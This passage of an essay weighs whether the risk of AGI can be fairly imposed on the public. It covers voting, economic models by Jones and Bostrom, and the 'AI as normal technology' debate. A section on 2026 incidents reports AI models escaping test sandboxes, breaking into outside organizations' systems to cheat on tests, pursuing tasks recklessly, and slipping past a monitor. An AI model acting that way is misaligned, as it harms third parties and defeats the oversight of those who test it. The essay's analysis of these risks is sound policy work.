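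Even if most voters don't understand the technology, they can say whether a government should enforce safety standards before an accident or punish companies afterwards, and whether certain systems should exist at all. Inventors never asked the public about the telegraph or the printing press, but those inventions didn't threaten to kill everyone, as AGI might.

### Whether voting can replace moving away

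The midterm elections of November 2026 came closer to meeting Häggström's condition but didn't meet it. More than half of voters told exit pollsters that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to Hickok and Rotenberg's *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (2026). Yet Mills reports a poll by the Republican firm Cygnal in which AI came last among the issues that had driven people's votes, at 1%. Both results could be right, because a voter can consider AI a major factor and still put another issue first.

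Local ballots on a different question, data centres, gave clearer results. The opposing side won 40 of 41 contests, and the public's concerns included electricity bills, water and the environment. A town that keeps a data centre out avoids its noise and its demand for water. But if the company builds the same centre elsewhere and trains the same model in it, the town still faces the same danger from AGI.

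American federal law in late 2026 still leaves most of the decision to the companies. On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed an accord under which each company will set up internal controls, hire outside auditors to check them and have a board committee review the results. Rugaber and colleagues report that the steps are voluntary, that some companies were already taking some of them, and that Trump called the accord "morally binding". The accord does not require any company to ask permission before training a more dangerous model.

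A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would do so. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, describes its main terms:

- a permanent ban on any system that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity;
- a pause on the most advanced AI until a new federal department has written safety rules;
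- federal approval before companies deploy advanced systems, with prison sentences of up to 20 years for some violations.

Several current employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. It had little chance in the Republican Congress of 2026, and because bills lapse when a Congress ends, its supporters would have to reintroduce it in January.

The next Congress may be more willing to act. Democrats will control both houses and say that the speed of AI development demands action, according to *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI's Worst Harms* (Associated Press, 2026). In a letter of 19 November, John Hickenlooper urged the candidates for Senate majority leader to consider banning AI systems that improve themselves without human control (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). One of them, Chris Van Hollen, answered that the American people should decide how companies develop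 AI, rather than "a small handful of tech leaders" (Giella, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*, 2026). Hashim expects a law in early 2027 that requires testing and approval of the most powerful models. To enact such a law, the Democrats, with 56 Senate seats, would need the votes of four Republican senators and the president's signature.

The public can hardly authorize what Congress decides about AI if it cannot hear the debate. Hickok and Rotenberg criticize Senate leader Chuck Schumer for holding much of the Senate's 2023 work on AI behind closed doors.

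Even an excellent law would not give people everything that moving away does. A family that moves away from a chemical plant becomes safer whatever its former neighbours decide, but a voter on the losing side stays exposed to the risk. However, regulation can protect people who could never afford to move, as aviation regulators protect everybody under a flight path. A law strict enough to make the risk very small could therefore replace the safety that people would otherwise get by moving, and an informed vote could give the decision some of the legitimacy of consent.

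Neither would do much for foreigners. Americans are about 4% of the world's population, and the other 96% have no vote on what American companies build. American voters likewise have no vote on what Chinese companies build. Sanders compares the problem to nuclear arms control and wants an agreement with China. In September the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, but Trump said he saw no reason to cooperate further while the United States was ahead.

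### Jones on growth and the risk of extinction

Even if people cannot refuse the risk, they might benefit enough to make it fair. AGI could speed up medical research and economic growth enough to benefit nearly everybody. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2024) calculates how much risk of extinction such growth would justify.

In his simplest model, AI makes everyone's consumption grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Society chooses how many years, T, to run it before switching it off and keeping the gains. It picks T to maximize

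e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT)),

where g is the growth rate, δ is the yearly risk, c₀ is present consumption and u is the value of a year of life at a given level of consumption. The first factor is the chance of surviving, and the second is how good life will be for the survivors. Running AI a little longer is worthwhile as long as

v(c) < g/δ,

where v(c) is the value of a year of life divided by what a person consumes in a year. Jones puts v at about 6 for Americans today. With g at 10% and δ at 1%, g/δ is 10, so society should start. But v rises as people get richer, because more consumption adds less to their lives and they have more to lose by dying. They should stop when v reaches 10.

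How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value.

| Value of each further doubling of consumption | Years of running AI | Consumption afterwards | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same as the last | 40 | 55 times as high | 33% |
| Half as much as the last | 4.5 | 1.6 times as high | 4% |

Two people who agree about the growth and the danger could therefore accept very different total risks. Under the assumption in the second row, wealth alone could never justify a risk above about 14%, because even unlimited consumption would make a year of life worth only a sixth more than it is today.

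Everyone in the model gets the same growth, which is a generous assumption. For one person, the condition for starting is that the extra yearly growth in her own consumption is more than six times the yearly risk. At Hubinger's risk figure of about 1% a year, she would need more than 6% of extra growth every year. A worker whose income stayed flat while shareholders grew rich should accept no risk for the sake of growth.

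### Bostrom on the deaths that delay would cause

Jones finds that people would accept much more risk if AI also lengthened their lives, because they would be risking years of life to gain more years. Nick Bostrom builds on this trade-off in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), where he compares developing superintelligence to a risky operation on a patient who will die without it, since everyone alive today will otherwise die.

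Suppose AI could keep people's yearly chance of dying as low as that of a healthy young adult. They would live for about 1,400 years on average. Someone with 40 years left would then gain expected years of life if

(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40,

where p is the chance that AI kills everyone. This holds for any p below 97%.

Unequal access weakens the argument less than one might expect. If a survivor had only a 1 in 10 chance of getting the treatment, she would expect 176 years of life on average, and the operation would still be worth a risk of up to 77%. At a 1 in 100 chance, the acceptable risk falls to 25%. It depends more on how many years the treatment adds. If AGI added ten years to everyone's life, the highest acceptable risk would be 20%.

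All these figures compare AGI now with no AGI ever, but most critics want to delay it. Bostrom takes delay into account, and a simple example shows the basic trade-off. About 0.75% of humanity dies each year. Suppose AGI built today would have a 10% chance of killing everyone, each year of safety research cuts the remaining risk by a tenth, and a safe AGI would save everyone still alive. Waiting a year would then lose 0.75% of humanity but reduce the risk by one percentage point, so the delay is worthwhile. It remains worthwhile for four years, until the risk is about 6.6%. After that, waiting another year would lose more lives than it saved. Bostrom's own models often favour reaching AGI quickly and then pausing briefly before putting it fully to use.

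The models include only people alive now and depend on untested guesses about medicine. If those guesses are roughly right, opponents of AGI have to admit that a great many people could die because of a long delay. Those possible deaths are a much better argument for taking the risk than any comparison with cars.

Bostrom's comparison with surgery leaves out that a surgeon needs the patient's consent. A patient may refuse an operation that would probably save her, and a surgeon who operated anyway would wrong her even if she recovered. People also have different reasons to accept the risk from AGI. A dying man of 80 has little to lose, whereas a healthy woman of 20 could wait several decades for a safer version. Calculations of this kind show that many people could reasonably choose the risk, but not that a company may choose it for them.

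### Who has gained so far

Falling prices are the best evidence that the benefits of AI will spread. The research group Epoch AI (2026) estimates in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. Getting 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. At that price, a student in a poor country with a phone and an internet connection can afford help that only a rich company could have bought a few years ago.

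Workers' share of US income has fallen. Employees' pay and benefits were 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, and the *International Business Times* reported that 2026 was on track to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. In an economy of roughly $32 trillion, one percentage point is about $320 billion a year, or more than $900 for each resident. The decline doesn't prove that AI is making workers poorer. The share had already been falling, partly for other reasons, and workers can earn more from a smaller share if total income grows enough. If total income grew by 10% while their share fell from 50% to 49%, workers as a group would earn about 8% more.

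Stock market gains have been less evenly shared. Spending on data centres has pushed up share prices, and Rugaber and colleagues report that this has boosted the investment accounts of higher-income Americans. Andrew Mamo, who advised several Democratic campaigns in 2026, heard voters ask who would benefit from a rapidly changing economy and admitted that policymakers did not yet have good answers to workers' fears.

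Trump said the companies had agreed to give more money to schools near their data centres or to help lower energy costs. That may be fair compensation for living beside a data centre, but the neighbours face no more danger from AGI than anyone else.

### Whether a hoped-for benefit can count as repayment

The benefits that could justify a large risk from AGI, such as a cure for ageing, are only hoped for, whereas the people living near the factory in Hansson's example already have the products that justify their exposure to risk.

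A defender can answer that the harm, like the benefit, is only a possibility. If a developer imposes a chance of death, it seems fair to count a chance of a longer life in return. This reply is sound but limited. Insurance also gives people only a chance of payment, and people still value it.

The owner of a winning lottery ticket can claim the prize, but someone who survives the arrival of AGI has no such claim on the companies' profits or on the medicines they develop. She has to hope that they or some future government will share. An uncertain benefit can compensate her for the risk if the odds are good and she is entitled to her share when it arrives. Without that entitlement, the developer is counting a gift it hasn't promised to make. The companies do say that they want everyone to benefit, and Dwyer told the New York council so on OpenAI's behalf, but a bystander can't enforce a statement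 of intent.

Governments could give the public a claim on AI companies' wealth before AGI arrives. In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill for a public wealth fund, which the largest AI companies would finance through a one-time tax on their stock. If such a fund held $1 trillion and paid out 4% a year, each American would get about $118 a year. That is far too little to offset a serious risk of death, though the payment would grow if the companies grew. The public could win such a claim more easily now than later, because companies still need workers, customers and permission to build. If AGI replaced most workers, the public would have less to bargain with.

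### Hansson's rule applied to AGI

Hansson's rule requires an equitable system that works to each exposed person's advantage. AGI lacks two of the features that usually help meet this rule. Bystanders do not impose a comparable risk on developers, and no law could change that without having everyone train frontier models. People also cannot escape an extinction by moving away. The rule does not strictly require either feature, so AGI could still satisfy it through its benefits.

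Whether AGI is worth the risk for a person depends on how large the risk is, how much she could gain and how long she could safely wait. It may already be worth the risk for a very ill person, on Bostrom's figures. It probably isn't for a healthy young person if Hubinger is right about the danger and a few years of research would reduce it. Policy can improve the trade-off for both by requiring proof of safety before training and spending more on safety research.

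The requirement of equity is not met today, but governments could do much more to meet it. They could give the public a share in the companies, guarantee access to the medicines, make developers pay for smaller accidents even without proof of fault, and let voters decide whether to build AGI after hearing the arguments. People in poorer countries would need separate arrangements, because they face the same risk of extinction but own little of the industry and can't tax it or vote on whether to build AGI. If the whole world shared the payout from the $1 trillion fund, each person would receive less than $5 a year. Future people can't take part in any arrangement, though AGI might give them a far better world or prevent them from ever existing.

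## Whether treating AI as a normal technology restores the missing features

A defender who accepts that the risk from AGI is neither mutual nor avoidable can still argue that most published estimates of its size rest on a mistaken view of AI. *AI as Normal Technology*, by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, is the best-known version of this argument. It was published in April 2025 by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to resemble electricity or the internet in having large effects, spreading slowly, and being controllable by existing institutions. If they are right, the risk might be small enough to tolerate even though it is not mutual.

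### What "normal" means

Narayanan and Kapoor use the phrase "normal technology" as a description of AI today, a prediction about its foreseeable future and a prescription for how to treat it. They see AI as a tool, think it will remain one, and argue that people can and should stay in control of it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. The prescription depends heavily on the prediction, because a policy that suits a tool could be disastrous for a system that pursued goals of its own.

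A normal technology can still be harmful. The Industrial Revolution was normal in this sense, and it brought harsh working conditions and exploitation. Narayanan and Kapoor say AI could bring mass surveillance, heavy job losses in some occupations and the decline of democracy, among other things. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they add that powerful technologies, including the car, have always had unforeseen social effects. They say they would have preferred the title "AI as Technology", but doubted that it would convey their disagreement with people who expect superintelligence.

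"AI as Normal Technology" also limits its claim in ways that matter for safety. It leaves out military AI, and it presents its forecast as the median outcome without giving probabilities for the others. A median forecast can be correct even if there is a substantial chance of something much worse. A nuclear regulator has to consider the worst year in 100,000, even though a station has no accident in the median year.

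### Electrification and the speed of change

The prediction depends on distinguishing between inventing an AI method, building products with it and getting people to use them. Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is electrification. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station, electricity did little for productivity. Factory owners had to redesign their buildings around production lines, reorganize the work and change how they hired and trained people before productivity improved.

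"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that AI will spread especially slowly where mistakes are dangerous. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in use. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting diagnoses that doctors had already made. Even outside such fields, many people can use AI without using it much. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but this use amounted to between 0.5% and 3.5% of work hours.

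The fullest reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The group, which forecasts very rapid AI progress, thinks they focus on the most cautious users, while the boldest determine how fast AI is adopted. It cites one study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their hospitals to adopt it, and another in which use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. The group also argues that the most important users are AI companies themselves, governments and armed forces. An AI company can use its newest model for research without first rebuilding a factory.

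The history of electrification is good evidence about how AI will affect productivity and jobs, but much weaker evidence about whether it will cause a catastrophe. Slow adoption protects people only from harms that require wide adoption, and a company can run a dangerous model before the model has any customers.

### Control and resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep growing, but they deny that capability must turn into power, meaning the ability to change the world, because people can audit a system, monitor it, limit its access to what a task requires and install automatic shut-offs. They also doubt that AI will far surpass people who have AI's help, except at a few tasks. Mathematics now looks like one of the exceptions, because AI has solved problems that people had failed to solve for decades. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that a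 proof gives a system no power over anything.

The AI Futures Project agrees that such controls are valuable while AI is near human ability, but doubts that they would hold against something much cleverer. In its analogy, good passwords and spam filters are usually enough for a company, but an intelligence agency must also make sure that its own staff aren't working for the enemy. On this view, a developer must know what its AI system is trying to do as well as restrict what it can reach.

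Narayanan and Kapoor favour a policy of resilience, which means preparing society to absorb shocks and limit the damage. They contrast it with nonproliferation, which keeps powerful AI in few hands through measures such as licences and bans on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. They think nonproliferation is hard to enforce, because the knowledge is already widespread, and that it creates single points of failure. If thousands of products depend on one company's model, a flaw in that model affects all of them, much as computer worms once spread through Microsoft Windows.

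Resilience is a sound response to accidents that leave most people able to recover, and it could keep some accidents from becoming disasters. Resilience would be no help after an extinction, so a defender who relies on it must already believe that extinction is very unlikely.

### Nuclear power as the better comparison

Narayanan and Kapoor think AI accidents are better compared to nuclear power than to nuclear weapons, a common analogy for AI. They argue that a country that lets its hospitals or banks use badly tested AI will mostly harm itself, so governments have little reason to compete by neglecting safety. Countries raced to build nuclear weapons, but they did not race to build unsafe power stations. Because the danger was local, the public in many countries turned against nuclear power and severely limited its growth.

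This argument is convincing for many uses of AI. When New York City released a chatbot that told businesses to break the law, the harm fell on New Yorkers, who could complain to the officials responsible. The argument is less convincing for a system connected to the internet, which can do damage in another country as easily as in its own. Narayanan and Kapoor confine the argument to accidents with otherwise benign applications, and treat cyberattacks on foreign countries as misuse. The loss of control that Häggström fears is neither misuse nor an accident with a benign application, and its harm would not be local.

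The comparison with nuclear power also supports more regulation than Narayanan and Kapoor want. A company can't run a reactor until it has shown a regulator that the plant is safe enough. They think AI's risks are too hard to establish before deployment for such rules to work well. They would keep existing safety standards when companies add AI in fields like aviation and medicine, but those standards don't cover the training of a general model. Anyone who takes nuclear power as the precedent has to explain why AI developers shouldn't also have to prove safety first.

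### Self-driving cars and the market for safety

Narayanan and Kapoor use self-driving cars to argue that companies with poor safety tend to lose. Waymo was cautious about putting its cars on the road and had the best safety results. Cruise was more aggressive, had worse results, lost its licence and fell behind. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which was notoriously lax about safety. Tesla was facing lawsuits and scrutiny from regulators. They think safety helped cause these outcomes, and that regulation played a small but helpful part.

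Four companies are a small sample, and Waymo also had an early start and a rich parent. Regulation seems to have contributed more than "AI as Normal Technology" suggests, since Cruise fell behind partly because officials took away its licence. The example therefore fits Gates's account of the car better than Huang's claim about market forces.

It also depends on people being able to see who caused the harm. Narayanan and Kapoor make this point themselves by comparing cars with social media. When a self-driving car hits somebody, everyone knows whose car it was, and the company's reputation suffers at once. Researchers still disagree about how much harm social media has done, and social media companies have faced much weaker market penalties.

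Competition can also work against safety. In NYU Tandon's *What Went Wrong*, the computer scientist Justin Cappos says that competitive pressure gives AI companies little incentive to impose safety controls on their own. Narayanan and Kapoor describe similar races among steamboat operators, meatpackers and mine owners, which ended once regulation made companies pay for poor safety. Those industries could still improve after they had injured many people.

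### Whether catastrophic misalignment is "speculative"

Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative if nobody knows whether its true value is zero and further research could settle the matter. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course to hit Earth or not, and more measurements resolved the question. They argue that nuclear war is different because its probability reflects how events might unfold, and further observation is unlikely to settle it now.

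Narayanan and Kapoor put catastrophic misalignment in the first category. In the standard thought experiment, an AI told to make paperclips takes over the world's resources to make more of them. They reply that a system that took its goals so literally would fail much earlier. For example, a robot that stole paperclips when told to fetch them quickly would soon be sent back to be fixed. A different system might behave well until it had enough power to do otherwise. They consider this an important engineering problem and think AI can help people detect it.

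The AI Futures Project rejects the distinction because forecasters disagree widely about nuclear war too. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of the estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 were below 16% and a quarter above 40%. Someone with perfect foresight would put the probability of catastrophe from AI or nuclear war at either 0% or 100%. The group also points out that some harms Narayanan and Kapoor take seriously, such as the erosion of social trust, are speculative by their own definition.

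Even if the distinction holds, it doesn't justify giving a risk less attention. Before the new measurements, 2% was the right estimate of the chance of impact for anyone planning around the asteroid YR4, and astronomers responded by watching it closely. For one person, a 2% chance that an asteroid is certain to hit is as dangerous as any other 2% chance of the same harm. Watching an asteroid doesn't make it more likely to hit, but some research on advanced AI requires building more of it. If research can settle whether the danger is real, that is a reason to do it before building the system.

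The AI Futures Project compares the dismissal of speculative risks with early reactions to COVID-19. In March 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen described two camps, one that extrapolated from the speed at which the virus was spreading and one that relied on the fact that the world seldom changes quickly. The first camp was right. One success proves little, and the AI Futures Project admits that other scares, like the one over Halley's Comet in 1910, came to nothing. It makes a stronger case for the narrower claim that people who are very unsure about a danger shouldn't act as if they were sure it was absent.

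### Whether the probabilities mean anything

Narayanan and Kapoor recognize two good ways to estimate a probability. An insurer can count past car accidents, which form a reference class (a set of similar events). A poker player can calculate the odds from an exact model of the game. AI catastrophe has neither, so they regard published estimates of its probability as personal judgements that are unfit to guide policy.

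The criticism that figures for AGI risk lack a reference class is largely right. But a claim that the risk is negligible lacks one too, so a defender of the analogy can't show that AGI is as safe as driving. Cars do have a reference class, which is one of the largest differences between the two cases.

Narayanan and Kapoor's second argument is that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Many reasonable people reject the belief that AI may kill everyone. But reasonable people also reject the belief that building AGI is safe, and a company that acts on that belief exposes them to the consequences. The principle protects a person's own choices well but gives less guidance when one party's freedom endangers another.

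The legal scholar Paul Ohm, reviewing their work for the online law journal Jotwell in June 2026, praised the word "normal" for putting the burden of proof on people who think AI will be unlike any earlier technology. That is reasonable for a prediction, since most forecasts of a complete break with the past have been wrong. But Hansson's burden of proof concerns permission, and it falls on whoever wants to impose the risk. Even if a critic can't prove that AGI will be abnormal, its developer might still be unable to prove that it will be safe.

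### Thompson and the case for extraordinary measures

Some readers accept that AI is a normal technology for the economy but not for safety. The journalist Derek Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, called the essay one of the best pieces of writing on AI. He noted in May 2026 that US growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and jobs and pay were rising even for radiologists, who had seemed vulnerable. But he worried about AI's use in cyberattacks and biological weapons, and about dangerous abilities that surprise even developers. He concluded that AI was abnormal enough to justify extraordinary rules on what companies may sell.

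Kapoor and Narayanan answered him in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They concede that slow diffusion does not protect against misuse, because an attacker doesn't have to reorganize a company before doing harm. Their argument about misuse depends instead on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. For years, anyone has been able to use tools that find software flaws far faster than people can, and defenders have gained a great deal from them. A biological attacker still has to buy materials and equipment, so governments can screen orders whether or not AI helped with the plan.

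They call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it does three things:

- it restricts an activity because of harms that nobody has yet demonstrated;
- it restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm;
- it bypasses normal government, for instance through emergency powers.

Kapoor and Narayanan have good historical reasons to be cautious about restricting AI. In the 1990s the US government restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Encryption later made online banking possible. Nuclear nonproliferation has taken decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, although bomb-makers need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI doesn't depend on a similarly scarce material, and Kapoor and Narayanan say open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones.

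Their test allows more regulation of AGI than it first appears to. A law requiring developers to prove safety before training a frontier model would be precautionary, but if Congress passed it in the usual way, it wouldn't bypass normal government. It also wouldn't restrict a bystander, because a company whose own system escapes its control has created the danger, whereas a company whose chatbot is misused by a terrorist has only supplied a tool. The law would therefore have one of the three marks of an extraordinary measure, as do the rules for nuclear reactors.

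Kapoor and Narayanan also admit that the US government has been bad at building resilience, which requires legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies. They would rather fix that weakness than rely on executive power. Until it is fixed, a defender of the analogy can't count resilience as an existing protection.

### The exception for a discontinuity

In a July 2026 keynote in Seoul, published as *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026), Narayanan said that the framework is correct "unless and until" some future discontinuity occurs. His example was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build successively better AI systems. He takes the possibility seriously but says he isn't very worried about it, and he doubts that any laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work.

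Ten months earlier, in their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor had said that their thesis would hold even if AI began to improve itself. They argued that many limits on AI's power lie outside the system, so better technical design can't remove them. The two statements are compatible if gradual self-improvement leaves those limits in place and only abrupt self-improvement would remove them. The AI Futures Project answers that change needn't be abrupt to be dangerous, and compares it to the slope of Mount Everest, which is continuous but which you wouldn't want to ski down.

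The exception covers recursive self-improvement, the event that worries critics most. Thompson reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance of reaching it by 2028 at 60%. That is another personal judgement, and reaching it might change less than Clark expects. But defenders cannot use the framework to dismiss the danger from self-improving AI if someone who helped develop it says the framework may not apply to such AI.

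### The test incidents of 2026

Events in the summer of 2026 tested this view in practice. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, one of them unreleased, had escaped a closed test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that they did this to cheat on the test. According to NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*, Hugging Face had detected the intrusion itself and only later learned where it came from.

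Anthropic then searched its own records and found the incidents in which its Claude models had entered outside systems during tests. At first it knew of three affected organizations. Chan (2026) reported in *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* that two of them had not noticed anything. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case, in which the UK AI Security Institute reported that a Claude model had taken unauthorized actions on the internet during the institute's own tests.

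There is a good case for calling these normal accidents. Anthropic believes proper isolation from the internet would have prevented all four of its incidents. It found that the models kept to their assigned tasks and never tried to hide what they did. The company has since improved its monitoring and added tests for this behaviour. In a simulated repeat of the worst incident, the model responsible took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models about 30%.

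Some commentators thought the public reaction did more harm than the incidents. In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (2026), the legal scholar Kate Klonick argues that self-serving industry hype steers regulators towards the wrong fixes. In *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives* (2026), Eoin Higgins says that OpenAI had simply failed to restrict its agents properly. The response at Hugging Face also supports the argument for resilience. Platformer reports that the company couldn't use the leading American models to defend itself, because the US government had made their developers limit the models' cybersecurity abilities. It used Chinese models instead.

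But the incidents count against a central part of the thesis. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in their guide that risks arise when companies deploy AI, not when they develop it. These models were still being tested, and they harmed organizations that had no part in the tests. A critic of OpenAI told the broadcaster KQED that the Hugging Face breach was the first very big case of a model actually harming a third party. According to the essay, a badly behaved system such as the paperclip robot would fail early, in a setting where little was at stake, but here the early test caused the harm.

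A defender of the thesis could count connecting a model to the internet as deployment, even inside a laboratory. That would preserve the thesis, but rules about deployment would have to cover what companies do before release, which is much of what critics have asked for.

Anthropic's changing explanation is also a reason for caution. It first described its incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly stated that they were in a simulation. After a longer investigation, it concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had pursued their tasks recklessly. Its audits before release had not detected misalignment this severe. When Anthropic tested one new type of monitor on the records, the monitor missed the worst incident because the model's stated reasoning led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake.

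The failures were limited, and the companies could learn from them, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. But developers also imposed one-way risks on outsiders before deployment, which the thesis had given people less reason to expect. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) returned to the subject in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, which they present as a middle ground between the cybersecurity and AI safety communities.

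### The four features in a normal world

If AI does turn out to be a normal technology, the risk to each person could be small. AI would injure people through bad medical advice, faulty machines and crimes, and regulators could count the injuries and respond. But calling AI normal does not make it safer, so the view justifies a low estimate of the risk only to the extent that there is reason to believe it. For aircraft, the evidence that the risk is small comes from tens of millions of flight hours a year.

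Treating AI as a normal technology changes less about who imposes the risk. On this view, much of the danger would come from the many people and firms that use AI, so it would be somewhat more mutual than the danger from training frontier models. Two companies whose AI systems trade with each other, for example, might endanger each other equally. But a patient would still pose no danger to the hospital whose software misses her sepsis, and someone who never uses AI would pose none to its developers.

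People could avoid some of these harms by choosing another hospital or refusing to ride in a self-driving car. They could hardly avoid mass surveillance or a collapse in demand for their trade, and they still couldn't escape extinction. For these harms, the view that AI is a normal technology only gives a reason to think people won't need to escape them.

Narayanan and Kapoor are more cautious about AI's benefits than many of the people who cite them. They expect AI to mirror earlier technologies in capitalist societies, and give inequality as an example. They want governments to spread the gains, strengthen social safety nets and tax AI companies to support journalism and the arts. Ohm thinks they should say more about the concentration of power in a few companies. Slow diffusion also delays the benefits, so people could bear the early risks for decades before they benefited much.

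### What an undecided person should conclude

Suppose somebody is 90% confident that AI is a normal technology and assumes, generously, that it then has no chance of killing everyone. She thinks that if it isn't normal, the chance of extinction within ten years is 10%. Her total estimate is

0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 10% = 1%.

A 1 percent risk spread over ten years is about 1 in 1,000 a year, which is ten times the British limit for the public and about nine times an American's risk of dying on the roads. Across eight billion people, a 1 percent risk means 80 million expected deaths. Although she mostly agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor, the risk is still intolerable by ordinary safety standards.

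The table shows how confident she would have to be before the average yearly risk fell to various levels.

| Yearly risk to each person | If the risk otherwise is 1% | If it is 10% | If it is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 (British limit for the public) | 90% | 99% | 99.8% |
| 1 in 100,000 (benchmark for new nuclear stations) | 99% | 99.9% | 99.98% |
| 1 in a million ("broadly acceptable") | 99.9% | 99.99% | 99.998% |

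The first column partly supports the defender's case. A person who is 90% confident that AI is a normal technology, and who thinks even an abnormal AI would have only a 1% chance of killing everyone, arrives at a risk equal to the British limit and slightly below the American risk from traffic. With the other figures she needs at least 99% confidence, which is a lot to have in any theory about the economy and technology of the coming decades.

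Narayanan and Kapoor would object, correctly, that she invented these numbers, so the 1% shouldn't be mistaken for a measurement. It is more useful to work backward from the table to find how confident someone must be to call the risk tolerable.

Restrictions could also do harm, so the arithmetic doesn't prove that they would help. If a licensing law halved the danger from abnormal AI, it would cut her total risk from 1% to 0.5%. But if AI is normal, the law might make things worse by concentrating the technology in a few companies. To cancel the gain, it would have to raise the chance of extinction in a normal world by about 0.56 percentage points, since 0.9 × 0.56% is about 0.5%. Narayanan and Kapoor think the systemic risks of a normal world are very serious but unlikely to be existential, so an increase that large seems improbable. Their better objection is that the law might not work.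 If it removed only a hundredth of the danger, it would lower her total by 0.01 percentage points, and the harm to competition and freedom could easily outweigh that.

Slow diffusion also reduces the losses from delaying stronger models. If organizations take decades to absorb a new technology, they could keep benefiting from existing models for years while developers paused work on stronger ones. The pause would mainly hurt people who need the newest models immediately, such as those defending computers against attack.

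She can support many of the proposed policies without choosing between the two views. The AI Futures Project describes itself as perhaps 75% allied with Narayanan and Kapoor, and both want developers to be more open, companies to report incidents, and the law to protect whistleblowers. They disagree over measures such as releasing powerful models openly, which would spread control more widely if AI is a normal technology but might make a dangerous system impossible to recall if it isn't. At 90% confidence, she could reasonably let most uses of AI spread under ordinary rules and still demand proof of safety before anyone runs a system that can improve itself.
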